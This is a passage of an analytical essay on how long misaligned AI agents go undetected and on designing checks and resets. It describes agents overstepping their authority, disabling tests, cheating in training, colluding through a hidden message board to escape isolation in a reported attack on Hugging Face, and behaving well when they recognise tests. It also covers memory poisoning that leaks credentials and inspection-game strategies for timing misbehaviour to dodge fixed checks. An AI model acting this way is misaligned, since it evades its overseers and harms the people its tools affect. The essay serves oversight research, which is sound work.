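The proof reverses an inequality. If the new level diverges at the threshold α_c, the largest losses occur just above it, so a loss greater than y requires α to fall within a narrow band above α_c. The proof instead requires α to lie above that band. The band shrinks to nothing as y grows, so the proof's inequality would make an infinite loss as likely as crossing the threshold.

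With the inequality corrected, the fifth premise produces a power law. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that a quantity has a power-law tail if it diverges as an inverse power of a variable with positive density at zero. For example, if the new level of x grows like 1/√(α − α_c) and the loss is proportional to that level, the loss has a tail exponent of 2.

But Perrier's running example does not diverge. It is a "fold" with the potential x³ − αx, whose stable level is √(α/3). That level rises smoothly from zero at the threshold, α = 0, to 0.06 at α = 0.01 and 0.58 at α = 1, so the jump is small close to the threshold. When α is negative, the potential has no stable level, so the example also lacks the safe state in the second premise.

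In the fold example, a large loss requires α to be far above the threshold, where an approximation meant for values near the threshold may not hold. If the loss is proportional to x², it is also proportional to α, so the distribution of α determines the shape of the tail. Losses are bounded if α is bounded, exponential if α is exponential, and follow a power law if α does. Perrier acknowledges that several kinds of tail are possible, but gets the power law by assuming a suitable distribution for α.

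The model does not include time, so it can describe the size of losses but not how long episodes last or how often to check for them. The accompanying practical advice to monitor such parameters and keep them away from dangerous thresholds is sensible whether or not the losses have a heavy tail.

### Evidence of growth during episodes

Damage grows exponentially only if existing damage speeds up further damage. An agent that disables one test a day does not meet this condition, but it might if other agents learned the habit from it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) model such spread as an epidemic. Their central quantity, R₀, is the average number of other agents that one unsafe agent makes unsafe before it recovers or someone contains it. If R₀ is below 1, the expected size of an outbreak is finite, with a total of two agents at R₀ = 0.5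 and ten at R₀ = 0.9.

In such a model, the monitoring interval can determine whether the number of unsafe agents grows. Suppose an unsafe agent contacts two others a day and 40% of them adopt its behaviour. Each agent is checked every T days, and only these checks, which never miss unsafe behaviour, stop it. If each agent has its own schedule, an unsafe agent stays unsafe for T/2 days on average and passes its behaviour to 0.4T others. The outbreak dies out if T is less than 2.5 days, because each unsafe agent then converts fewer than one other on average.

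Wu and colleagues measured how readily agents continue unsafe work by giving each agent a history in which a prohibited action was about to happen and telling it to continue. Across four model set-ups and 20 scenarios, agents carried out the action 40% to 95% of the time, compared with 0% to 5% for prohibited actions in normal tasks. The histories came from a model altered to refuse less. The experiment did not test whether the affected agents would influence others in turn, so it provides no estimate of R₀.

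In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that messages they had optimised to spread did pass from agent to agent. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. In chains of up to ten agents, an idea sometimes kept spreading while its original content faded, so the number of affected agents may grow faster than the damage. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Ordinary mistakes can spread too. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a single false claim passes between agents that reuse each other's output.

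In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but one of them set up a shared message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that more than 50 agents joined it within a few hours and about 1,200 within five days, of which about 700 took part in the attack. The number of agents doubled between five and six times in the first few hours but fewer than five times in the following days, so no constant growth rate fits. Numbers rose when OpenAI launched new batches of agents, and activity fell when many runs ended, so the schedule of the experiments explains much of the growth.

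The agents' access grew in steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents reached the internet on 26 May and gained administrator rights on an internal package server on 26 June. OpenAI had rebuilt the server by 8 July, but agents regained internet access that day and had administrator-level or similar access to several Hugging Face clusters by 12 July. Each gain plausibly made the next one easier, though access has no natural unit for measuring how fast it grew.

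Training can also make a problem grow. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and that training reinforced the cheating.

### Why growth stops

Every such process eventually runs out of agents, accounts or machines to affect. In the standard epidemic model, growth slows as fewer people remain to be infected. The growth rate in the counties Beare and Toda studied could stay constant because fewer than 0.06% of Americans had a confirmed case.

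A limit on total damage always makes the mean damage finite, but the mean may depend heavily on the limit. If the average undetected time is 30 days and damage doubles every 15 days, the mean is 22 units when damage stops at 1,000 units and 166 when it stops at a million. In such cases, restricting what an agent can reach is a direct way to lower the expected loss. If damage doubles every 30 days instead, a limit of 1,000 units lowers the mean only from 3.3 to 3.2.

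Growing damage can also attract attention. If each unit of damage adds k to the hazard rate of detection, the chance that damage exceeds h becomes

h^(−μ/g) × e^(−k(h − 1)/g),

a power law with an exponential cutoff. In the 15-day case, let each unit add 0.001 per day to the hazard rate. The chance of more than 100 units falls from 3.6% to 0.4%, and the chance of more than 1,000 falls from 0.7% to practically zero.

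Visible damage ends the undetected period only if whoever notices it also finds its cause. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out OpenAI's package server, and the company opened a security incident the next day. The people leading the response did not know the significance of the agents' message board. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

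## When a reset does not give a fresh start

Engineers corrected the coding agent on day 16, and it disabled tests again on day 40. That could be a new fault, or the old one could have survived the correction. The models so far use the renewal assumption, under which every reset gives a fresh start and any later fault is new.

### What the renewal assumption allows

The renewal assumption holds if all cycles have the same probability distribution and are independent of one another. The first cycle runs from deployment to the first reset, and each later one from one reset to the next. A cycle consists of the safe time before an onset, the undetected time and the response time. These times may still depend on one another within a cycle. For example, an episode that starts late may take longer to find.

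General probability then provides a shortcut, the *renewal-reward theorem*. If the mean cycle is finite, the long-run share of time that the system is unsafe equals

mean unsafe time per cycle / mean length of a cycle.

If weekly checks are perfect, correction is immediate and the next onset comes an average of one year after each reset, then the average cycle lasts 368.5 days. The system is unsafe for an average of 3.5 of those days, or 0.95% of the time. This fraction depends only on the mean unsafe time and the mean cycle length, not on the shapes of their distributions. Dividing the mean damage per cycle by the mean cycle length in days gives the long-run damage per day.

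The assumption can fail because resets leave the system in worse condition than it was at deployment. The ratio still works in that case if the averages come from cycles that began with a reset. Dependence between cycles is harder to deal with. If one cause survives the resets and produces a dozen episodes, a company may learn little more from them than it would from a single episode.

### Stochastic resetting

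Physicists study a similar problem under the name *stochastic resetting*. Evans and Majumdar (2011), in *Diffusion with Stochastic Resetting*, considered a particle that moves at random along a line until it hits a target. Without resets, it is certain to hit the target eventually, but the mean time is infinite, as it was for the symmetric random walk. They then returned the particle to its starting point at random moments, at a constant rate r. The mean time became

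(e^(x√(r/D)) − 1)/r,

where x is the distance from the starting point to the target and D measures how fast the particle spreads.

Suppose the coding agent is 100 steps from safety and drifts without any pull (D = 1/2). With resets every 1,000 steps on average, it takes a mean of about 87,000 steps to become safe. With resets every 100,000 steps, it takes about 56,000. The mean time is shortest, at about 31,000 steps, when resets come about every 7,900 steps.

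These resets return the agent to a point 100 steps from safety, so a reset alone does not make it safe. Resets help because they cut off the very long excursions that made the mean time to reach safety infinite. Each stretch between resets has the same chance of reaching safety, whatever happened in earlier stretches, so the number of stretches needed follows a geometric distribution with a finite mean.

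If the agent already tends to move towards safety, the same resets slow it down. With a 60% chance of each step leading towards safety, it would need 500 steps on average to get there without resets. Returning it to its starting point every 500 steps on average would raise that to about 830.

*Stochastic Resetting and Applications* (Evans, Majumdar and Schehr, 2019) shows that the same renewal argument applies to any random process with resets at a constant rate. The system's state then depends only on where the last reset returned it and how long ago that was. The paper also considers resets to a randomly chosen earlier moment, which resemble restoring a backup that may already contain the fault.

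A reset can erase recent history but preserve the starting conditions. Evans and Majumdar also placed many particles at random distances from one target and reset each to its own starting point. In a typical arrangement, the chance that no particle has found the target falls exponentially with time. The average of this chance over all arrangements falls more slowly, as a power law, because in a few arrangements every particle starts far from the target and each reset returns it there.

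*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) applies renewal theory to language models that make repeated attempts at many problems. Suppose the chance of solving a problem in one attempt varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across problems. A model that stays with each problem until it succeeds needs an infinite number of attempts per success on average, just as repeated checks did under the same distribution. A model that moves to a new problem after every failure needs two attempts per success on average. The mean becomes finite because each reset draws a new difficulty, independent of the last. In practice, the supply of problems is limited, so the model eventually returns to the hard ones.

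Restarting a faulty AI system is more like retrying the same problem than drawing a new one. Replacing it with a separately developed model is closer to a new draw, although models from different companies share many errors.

### Irregular and partial resets

Heavy-tailed gaps between resets can prevent a system from settling into a steady pattern. *Ising Model with Power Law Resetting* (Anagha and Nagar, 2026) studies a model of a magnet that returns to a fixed magnetisation at power-law intervals. The distribution of the magnetisation eventually stops changing if the tail exponent of the intervals is above 1. Below 1, the mean interval is infinite and the distribution never settles, because the time since the last reset tends to grow with the age of the system. With an exponent of 1/2, there is a 50% chance that the last reset happened in the first half of the system's life so far, and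 a 20% chance that it happened in the first tenth.

Above the critical temperature, the magnet loses its magnetisation after each reset. Anagha and Nagar found that the distribution of magnetisation peaks at the reset value and at zero. By analogy, if an AI system slowly lost its alignment after each retraining, and its developers retrained it at similarly irregular intervals, it would often have either just been corrected or lost almost all of its alignment. Evaluations soon after retraining would greatly overstate how aligned it is.

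If a reset clears only part of a system, the mean time to return to safety can become infinite again. Suppose the coding agent's distance from safety is the sum of two parts, one from its current conversation and one from its saved notes. A restart clears the conversation, but the part from the notes continues its random walk. The mean return time stays infinite however often the company restarts the agent, because the notes alone can keep it unsafe for arbitrarily long.

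### Restarts that keep the same weights

A restart normally leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how often behaviour returns after such a restart. The researchers tested whether agents exceed their authority when nobody attacks them or tells them to. Each of the 648 tasks has a permitted solution and a tempting shortcut. For instance, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email can use the contact record it has received, or search private customer records and a manager's mailbox for extra detail. The researchers ran 13 models on the tasks four times, each time from a fresh start.

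Three of the models drifted, meaning they exceeded their authority, in more than half of their runs. On tasks where one of these models drifted at least once, it drifted in about 83% to 86% of runs.

Some of this repetition would happen by chance, because a model that drifts often will sometimes drift repeatedly on the same task even if its runs are independent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in 57% of runs. If every task had carried that same risk, the model would have drifted at least once on 97% of tasks, and it would have drifted in 59% of the runs on those tasks. Instead, it drifted at least once on 66% of tasks, and it drifted in 86% of the runs on those tasks. The risk was therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and fresh starts did not remove it. The same pattern appears in models that seldom drifted. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in 2.9% of runs, but on the tasks where it drifted at least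 once, it did so in 44% of runs, compared with 26% expected by chance.

The figure of 83% to 86% includes the run that first revealed the drift. The relevant figure for a reset is the chance that a new run drifts after an earlier one has. The published averages are not enough to calculate this chance exactly, but they imply it is between about 80% and 95% for the three models.

These rates come from a stress test. Cao and colleagues accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs had taken one of its shortcuts, so everyday rates could be much lower. The agents also faced the same task with the same tools every time, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of the weights from that of the surroundings. It did not test whether drift carries over from one session to the next. On 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one of eight models had a run that completed the task without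 drifting, so the shortcuts were usually avoidable.

### Memory, files and surroundings

Many agents keep records of their work and consult them in later tasks. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *memory drift* for cases in which a false or malicious record changes what an agent does. Restarting the agent does not help if it then retrieves the same record. The paper mostly concerns records planted by attackers, but an agent's own mistaken notes could persist in the same way.

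Deleting whatever looks suspicious may not help either. In one example from the paper, an airline-booking agent retrieves five records, including an odd-looking one that is harmless and a routine-looking one that contains an attacker's payment address. The agent sends the customer's credentials to that address and reports a successful booking. Only neutralising the routine-looking record prevents the leak.

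Pan and colleagues identify such records by returning to the moment before an action, neutralising one record and rerunning the rest of the task. With five records, this takes five extra runs for every action, so they do it in advance and train a smaller model on the results. That model can then estimate the risk of each record while the agent works.

An attacker may not need direct access to the memory. Chu describes an attack that planted records using only ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. Such records could also make a rollback ineffective if the company restores an old version of the model but keeps the current memory.

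Even a complete reset of the agent leaves its surroundings unchanged. In Cao and colleagues' tasks, the output of permitted tools includes details that contain no instructions but make an unauthorised next step look useful. A restarted agent that makes the same permitted call will see them again. Drift rates also varied by type of work, from 32% of runs in data and research tasks to 50% in office productivity tasks, so moving an agent to different work may change its risk more than restarting it would.

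The misaligned behaviour recurred quickly after OpenAI rebuilt its package server in the Hugging Face incident. The agents were still working on similar tasks and had the same reason to look for a way out.

### Copies and successors

Companies often run many copies of one model. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times, and those runs can represent four copies working on the task in parallel. For each of the three most drift-prone models, when one copy exceeds its authority, a second copy on the same task would also do so 80% to 95% of the time. The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence of a shared fault, because the agents involved were in contact and could influence one another.

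Suppose a company runs 20 copies of an AI model, each unsafe 1% of the time. All 20 are practically never unsafe at once if their faults are independent, but they are unsafe together 1% of the time if they share every fault. The average number of unsafe copies is 0.2 either way, but with shared faults the company cannot avoid the problem by switching to another copy. If it resets only the copy it caught, the other 19 continue as before.

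A shared fault is easier to find, however. If a weekly check has a 10% chance of catching it in any one copy, and the misses are independent, checking all 20 copies finds it 88% of the time. The company benefits only if it treats a fault found in one copy as present in all of them.

A fault can also persist after the model that had it is retired. According to Meir and colleagues, developers build some training sets by having a model attempt many problems and keeping the solutions that an automatic verifier accepts. If the verifier only checks that tests pass, it may accept solutions in which the coding agent disabled the failing tests. A new model trained on these solutions could learn to do the same. How often this happens depends on how many such solutions the verifier accepts and how strongly training reinforces them.

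*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes to maintain safety across versions by induction. Developers start with a system verified as safe and keep every upgrade within a safety margin. If the system leaves the margin, they halt it, redefine the margin and build a new verified checkpoint. The argument depends on every upgrade preserving safety. If each upgrade independently has a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that 100 in a row all do is about 37%.

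The proposal also relies on verification to detect the cause of a problem before it shows in behaviour. In the earlier example of a faulty update on day 1, a rollback to day 2 would restore a version of the coding agent that already had the fault but had not yet disabled a test.

### Corrections that remove the symptom

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) examines when restarting a failing coding agent helps. It concerns failure to complete tasks rather than misalignment, but one experiment shows how a reset can remove only a symptom. On four difficult tasks, the agent often ended its run with three invalid tool calls in a row. When this happened in the treated runs, the researchers replaced the conversation with a new one but kept all the agent's changes to the files.

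Failures of this type fell from 90% of runs to none. However, none of the 20 attempts with the reset solved its task, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57%. A company that counted only invalid tool calls would have considered the reset a complete success. The retained files may have contained wrong edits that prevented a solution, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

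The authorisation tests have a similar problem. When Cao and colleagues made one model plan its work before carrying it out, its drift rate fell from 61% to 8%. But among the runs without drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%, so much of the apparent improvement may have come from the model doing less.

### When retraining worked

*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) reports a much more successful kind of reset. It studies *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. Kolář trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to hack code and saved versions at different stages of misalignment. Further training returned every tested version to the model's original level of alignment.

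In this method, the model judges whether its own answers are ethical. Training then teaches it to prefer better answers to the ones it has rejected. Training on good answers alone did not work. When Kolář ran the method alongside the training on code hacking, the alignment score did not fall, although the source of the problem was still present.

This is evidence against the idea that a model's misalignment becomes irreversible at some point. It is also compatible with the persistence Cao and colleagues found, because retraining, unlike a restart, changes the weights.

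The result covers one small model and one way of making it misaligned, and the misalignment was mild on the scale used. Over five repetitions, the average final score was 91 with the method and 85 without any countermeasure. This six-point difference is hard to interpret because the judge, a larger language model, sometimes gave 85 or 90 to answers that contained no misalignment by human standards. The scores also measure only how well the reset had worked at the time of the test, whereas the renewal assumption depends on how long its effect lasts.

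Kolář also tried the method on a *sleeper agent*, a model that behaves normally until a trigger activates bad behaviour. The method detected and corrected the bad behaviour only after the trigger had activated it. Retraining of this kind can therefore remove a cause that lies in the weights, but only if that cause affects the model's behaviour during the retraining.

### What failed resets cost

This example uses the earlier system, with perfect weekly checks and one new onset a year, and assumes that 85% of resets leave the cause in place and that the behaviour then comes back after one day. The 85% is the persistence rate from the authorisation tests, used here for illustration because nobody has measured such a rate for a deployed system.

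After a successful reset, the system is safe for 365 days on average and then unsafe for 3.5. After a failed reset, it is safe for one day and unsafe for the six days until the next check. With 15% of resets succeeding and 85% failing, the average cycle lasts 61.2 days, of which 5.6 are unsafe. The system is unsafe 9.2% of the time, compared with 0.95% if every reset succeeded.

| Resets that leave the cause in place | Check two days after each reset | Share of time unsafe |
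|---|---|---|
| 0% | no | 0.95% |
| 50% | no | 2.5% |
| 80% | no | 6.9% |
| 85% | no | 9.2% |
| 85% | yes | 2.4% |
| 95% | no | 23% |
| 100% | no | 86% |

The company might not notice how serious the problem is, because no episode goes undetected for more than a week and the mean undetected time rises only from 3.5 to 5.6 days. The company would record about six onsets a year. If it put that rate into the simplest model, it would estimate that the system was unsafe 5.7% of the time. This estimate is too low because recurrences begin soon after a check, contrary to the assumption that onsets are unrelated to the schedule.

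One extra check two days after each reset lowers the unsafe share from 9.2% to 2.4%. This is slightly better than raising the success rate of resets from 15% to 50%, and probably much easier.

The calculation also assumes that every reset has its own 15% chance of success. Instead, 15% of causes might always respond to this kind of reset and the other 85% never. In that case, the company would, after 14 months on average, encounter a cause that never responds, and from then on the system would be unsafe six days out of seven. Cao and colleagues' data cannot show which assumption is better, because four runs per task are too few to distinguish a high risk from a certainty.

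A company would also struggle to tell from its own record which description is right. Ten failed resets in a row have a 20% chance under the first description and an 85% chance under the second. The company should try a different kind of reset after two or three failures rather than wait for ten.

Failed resets also reduce the value of a good monitor. Jain and Vedam give an example in which half of an agent's attempts would succeed if left alone. An alarm correctly flags 90% of the failing attempts and wrongly flags 10% of the successful ones, and each alarm triggers a restart. The alarm raises the overall success rate by 35 percentage points if fresh attempts succeed 80% of the time, but by only 2.5 points if they succeed 15% of the time. If fresh attempts always fail, the alarm lowers the overall success rate by 5 points.

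### Testing for independence

The most direct test is to compare the times from reset to next onset with the times from deployment to first onset. Under the renewal assumption, both follow the same distribution. If onsets come once a year at a constant rate, the chance that one falls within a week of a reset is 1.9%. The chance of two such recurrences after five resets is only about 0.3%, so a few resets should be enough to reveal strong persistence.

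The comparison needs onset dates reconstructed from logs, because detection dates depend on when checks are run. It must also include systems that have not yet had an onset and resets not yet followed by a recurrence. A standard log-rank test can include these cases by treating the time observed so far as a minimum. The company should also check as closely before incidents as after them, since closer checking after a reset will make recurrences seem to come sooner.

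Differences between systems can make it look as if resets do not give a fresh start when they do. Suppose half of a company's systems have an onset every year on average, the other half have one every ten years, and every reset works perfectly. The mean time to first onset is 5.5 years. Over a long period, the mean time between a reset and the next onset is 1.8 years, because the systems with yearly onsets contribute ten times as many resets. Similarly, Jain and Vedam note that mixing tasks can create dependence even if fresh attempts at each task are independent. The two mean times should therefore be compared within each system, or between systems with similar onset rates.

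With enough episodes, the company can also check whether short recurrence times tend to follow other short ones. To do so, it can repeatedly shuffle the order of the recurrence times and count how often the shuffled sequences are at least as clustered as the real one.

To find out where a cause survives, the company can recreate the unsafe state in a test environment and reset one component at a time. It might clear the conversation, then the memory, then the files, and then try an older version of the model. Each test needs several runs, because one clean run may be luck. If clearing the memory stops the behaviour and restarting the model does not, the company knows which reset to use. If only replacing the model works, the cause is probably in the weights.

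Showing that resets work takes far more data than showing that they fail. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of resets leave the cause in place, a company needs 29 resets without a recurrence. At one onset a year, that would take 29 years. A practical alternative is to plant a variety of faults in test copies, apply the usual correction to each copy and count how many faults return. The people who design the correction should not know which faults to expect, or they may design one that works only on those faults.

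## Behaviour that depends on when checks happen

The simplest model's mean undetected time of T/2 rests on the assumption that episodes begin at times unrelated to the check schedule. Failed resets break that assumption because faults return soon after a check. The mean approaches T if episodes tend to begin just after a check, and zero if they tend to begin just before one.

### Links that nobody intends

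Suppose a company reviews its coding agent every Friday afternoon, and half of all faults arrive with new versions. If it ships new versions on Friday evening, those faults go undetected for almost a week, and the mean across all faults is about 5.2 days. Shipping on Thursday evening instead cuts the mean to about 2.2 days without adding any reviews, provided that new faults become detectable within a day.

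Workload can have a similar effect. If an agent handles far more tasks in the last week of every four, reviewers may be too busy that week to do their weekly review. Skipping one review in four raises the mean undetected time from 0.5 to 0.75 weeks if onsets are spread evenly. If the busy week has five times as many onsets as each of the other weeks, the mean rises to 1.1 weeks. Holidays can also increase undetected time if agents keep working while reviewers are away.

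A company can check its records for a link between its review schedule and when misaligned behaviour begins. If there were no link, ten onsets in a row would fall in the first half of the interval between reviews only about 0.1% of the time. To find the cause of a link, the company could move its reviews to other days without announcing the change. Onsets that respond to the reviews will shift to match the new dates, while those caused by releases will keep following the release schedule.

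### Fixed and random schedules

Suppose whoever starts the misbehaviour, whether a person or an AI system, knows the fixed schedule of checks and wants to go undetected for as long as possible. The best time to start is just after a check, and the episode then lasts the full interval T.

If checks are purely random, meaning equally likely at every moment regardless of when the last one took place, an agent gains nothing by timing its misbehaviour. The mean wait for the next check is always T. That is also the longest possible wait under the fixed schedule, so random checks never shorten the mean delay. They are more useful against behaviour that can stop and start. A fixed schedule will never reveal an agent that misbehaves only between known checks and leaves no trace, whereas under random checks every hour of misbehaviour carries the same risk of detection.

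Other schedules combine some advantages of both. The table gives mean waits, in weeks, for perfect checks that happen once a week on average.

| Schedule | Onset unrelated to checks | Best-timed onset, checks hidden | Best-timed onset, checks noticed | Longest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every seven days, known | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every seven days, secret starting time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
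| One random time in each calendar week | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Purely random | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |

Keeping the starting time of regular checks secret requires no extra resources and removes any gain from timing misbehaviour around them, but noticing one check reveals when all the later ones will happen. With one check at a random time in each calendar week, noticing a check on Monday reveals that there won't be another until the next week. Only with the purely random schedule does noticing a check reveal nothing about when the next one will happen.

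### One hidden check

Many audits have a known deadline, such as the end of a year or a release, with room for an extra check before it. In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, Diamond (1982) worked out when to make the extra check. In the simplest version, the period has length 1 and ends with a check certain to find any violation. The inspector may add one perfect check at a hidden time. The violator chooses when to start and wants the longest expected delay before detection, while the inspector wants the shortest.

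If the violator knows the time of the extra check, the inspector's best choice is the midpoint. The violator then starts either at the beginning or just after the check, and delays detection by 0.5.

A hidden check can do better if its timing makes every start equally attractive. Let h(s) be the probability density of a check at time s. Suppose the violator postpones the start from s by a short time ds. This usually shortens the delay by ds. With probability h(s)ds, however, the check falls within that short time, and the violation then runs until the end of the period, a gain of about 1 − s. The loss and the expected gain cancel out if (1 − s)h(s) = 1, which gives

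h(s) = 1/(1 − s).

The total probability of a check must be 1. The integral of h from 0 to b is −ln(1 − b), which equals 1 when b = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The inspector therefore never checks in the last 37% of the period.

A violation that starts at time 0 lasts until the hidden check, so its expected delay is the mean time of that check:

∫₀ᵇ s/(1 − s) ds = −ln(1 − b) − b = 1 − b = 1/e ≈ 0.37.

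The density was chosen so that the delay is the same for every other start up to b. When a violation starts after b, less than 1/e of the period remains.

The inspector cannot guarantee an expected delay below 1/e. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, gives the violator's best strategy, which is to start immediately with probability 1/e and otherwise at a random time s before b, with density 1/(e(1 − s)²). Against this strategy, a check at any time up to b gives an expected delay of 1/e, and a later check gives a longer one.

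With a year between full audits, the hidden check limits the expected delay before detection to 134 days, compared with 183 for a known midyear check. The hidden check has a 50% chance of taking place in the first 144 days and never takes place after day 231. If it were equally likely on every day of the year, keeping the date secret would not improve on the known midyear check, because a violation that starts on the first day would still last half a year on average.

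If no episodes are timed around the checks and onsets are spread evenly over the year, the mean delay is 0.30 years with the hidden check and 0.25 years with the known midyear check, a difference of 18 days. The hidden check is better on average if more than about 28% of episodes are timed to exploit the schedule.

In practice, inspectors can often choose from only a few dates. Krieger shows that with four evenly spaced dates in a period, the inspector should use the first with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/3, the third with probability 5/12, and never use the last. The expected delay is then 0.43 of the period. It falls to 0.39 with 12 possible dates and 0.37 with 100, so a dozen dates provide most of the benefit of having more dates to choose from.

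### Missed violations and noticed checks

Keeping the time of a check secret helps less when the check often misses violations. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, extend the game to an extra check that can miss violations or raise false alarms, with the final check still perfect. Without false alarms, their solution gives an expected delay of e^(−p) of the period, where p is the extra check's detection probability. If the violator knows when the extra check will happen, the best choice of time gives 1/(1 + p). At p = 0.5, secrecy lowers the delay from 0.67 to 0.61 of the period. At p = 0.1, both delays are about 0.91, so a company with such a check should improve its detection probability before trying to hide its timing.

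In this model, the violator learns from a false alarm that the only hidden check is over, and starts the violation at once. This has only a small effect on the expected delay, which rises from 0.368 to 0.376 if an otherwise perfect check has a 10% chance of a false alarm.

Keeping check times secret gives no advantage if the violator notices every check and can react to it. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, study nuclear plants with two extra inspections in a period. The operator can start a violation at the beginning of the period or right after either inspection. With perfect inspections, the best times are fixed and evenly spaced, and the expected delay before detection is a third of the period. If each inspection misses half of all violations, the best times are one quarter and one half of the way through the period, and the expected delay rises to half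 the period. In *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), Avenhaus and Krieger find it surprising that fixed times are optimal once the operator can react. They are optimal because each noticed inspection starts a new period, so the operator no longer has to guess whether the next inspection is still to come.

The form of a check matters for AI systems because it affects whether the system can notice it. A new account, an unusual workload or a meeting invitation can reveal an audit even if its date was secret. A reviewer who reads the logs of ordinary work a week later gives the system no sign of the check during that work.

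### Organisations that adapt to audits

The people who run AI systems usually know far more about audit dates than the systems do. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release, and the Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large platforms. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates firms that adapt to such audits. A simulated firm reports a fairness measure in 12 rounds, and an auditor checks some of the reports against the true value.

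A firm that overstates the measure by five percentage points in every round is caught at the first audit. A firm that knows the audit dates and overstates it only in unaudited rounds is never caught under any of the five audit policies. Choosing the dates at random, as one policy does, doesn't help because the firm knows them in advance. Another policy adds audits after a suspicious result. It does worse than regular audits because it starts with only two and the firm never triggers more, which leaves ten rounds open to false reports instead of eight. An adaptive monitor such as Cadence, described earlier, would have the same weakness if an agent could predict its checks.

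Burnat and Davidson expect that with secret audit dates the firm could no longer be sure of escaping detection, but they did not test this. If every audit of a false report detects it, secret dates would catch persistent misconduct far more often than occasional misconduct. Suppose the auditor secretly draws four of the 12 rounds. A firm that misreports in eight rounds escapes only 0.2% of the time, but one that misreports in three escapes 25% of the time, and one that misreports once escapes 67% of the time.

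More frequent audits do not help if the firm also controls the evidence. In another simulation, the firm bases its reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000, which widens the auditor's margin of error from about three points to ten. An overstatement of five points then passes even if the auditor checks every round. A rule that treats any sample below 500 as a violation catches the firm at the first audit, but it would also penalise honest firms with few cases. The simulated firms follow scripts, and only some of the settings come from published audits of online platforms, so the results show weaknesses in audit policies but not how often firms exploit them.

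Penalties can also deter a firm from violating the rules at all. In the model with two noticed inspections, no misses and no false alarms, a violation doesn't pay if the penalty exceeds a third of what the firm would gain from a full period of violation. For a firm that would gain $1,000 a day and has a full audit once a year, the penalty would have to exceed about $122,000.

Monitoring can improve behaviour as well as reveal it. Suzuki (2026) argues in *When Monitoring Becomes Control* that continuous auditing changes a firm's own controls. For example, employees approve payments more carefully when software tracks approvals. Auditors conventionally multiply the risk that an error arises, the risk that the firm's controls fail to stop it, and the risk that the audit misses it. If they credit the whole benefit of monitoring to better detection and also lower their estimate of the risk that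 controls fail, they count part of the benefit twice. If the three risks are 50%, 40% and 10%, the overall risk is 2%. If monitoring halves only the second, the overall risk falls to 1%, but an auditor who halves both the second and the third will report 0.5%.

The onset rate λ can depend on the monitoring interval T, but the earlier formula for the best interval treats λ as fixed. If closer monitoring prevents some episodes, checks are worth more than the formula implies, and the interval should be shorter than the one it gives. Suzuki's paper is theoretical and leaves the strategic responses of managers largely to later work, so it gives no estimate of how much λ would change.

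### Systems that recognise tests

An AI system that doesn't know when checks are scheduled can still behave differently during one if it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as *evaluation awareness*. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and in some experiments models misbehaved less when they wrote this. The extent of evaluation awareness is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and mentioning a test may not affect its behaviour.

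Tests are less likely to detect misaligned behaviour when the system recognises them. If a test would reveal a problem half of the time, but the system recognises 80% of such tests and behaves well in them, the detection probability p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the mean undetected time becomes about six times as long. This assumes that recognition varies at random between tests, but a system may always recognise the same kind of test.

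Reviews of ordinary work largely avoid this difficulty, since the coding agent cannot tell which of its sessions someone will later read. Comparing these reviews with evaluations also helps estimate the effect of recognition. If an agent disables tests in 5% of its real sessions but in only 1% of evaluations with similar tasks, the evaluations may miss up to four fifths of the problem because the agent recognises them. Some of the gap could come from other differences between the two settings.

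One objection is that this evidence shows only that systems recognise tests, and that planning around a schedule is much harder. A system would have to know when checks take place, remember this between sessions and choose to wait. An agent that loses its memory after 40 minutes of work could hardly do so, which makes the objection convincing for such agents. For them, T/2 remains a better estimate of the undetected time than T, unless releases or workloads link the start of misaligned behaviour to the timing of checks.

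Hidden checks are useful even if the AI does not plan its behaviour around them. Krieger notes that engineers who make pessimistic assumptions about when a machine will fail arrive at essentially the same game, although the machine has no strategy. Hiding the time of a check therefore also protects against cases where misaligned behaviour is linked to releases or workloads and nobody has noticed. For routine reviews, a secret starting time gives this protection without lengthening the average delay.

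The objection will also weaken as agents keep longer memories and gain access to calendars and work schedules. Developers can test for planning directly by giving copies of the same agent different review schedules and comparing when episodes begin. If the copies otherwise do the same work and each one's episodes begin at times that follow its own schedule, the agent is responding to the checks.

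## How long recorded cases went undetected

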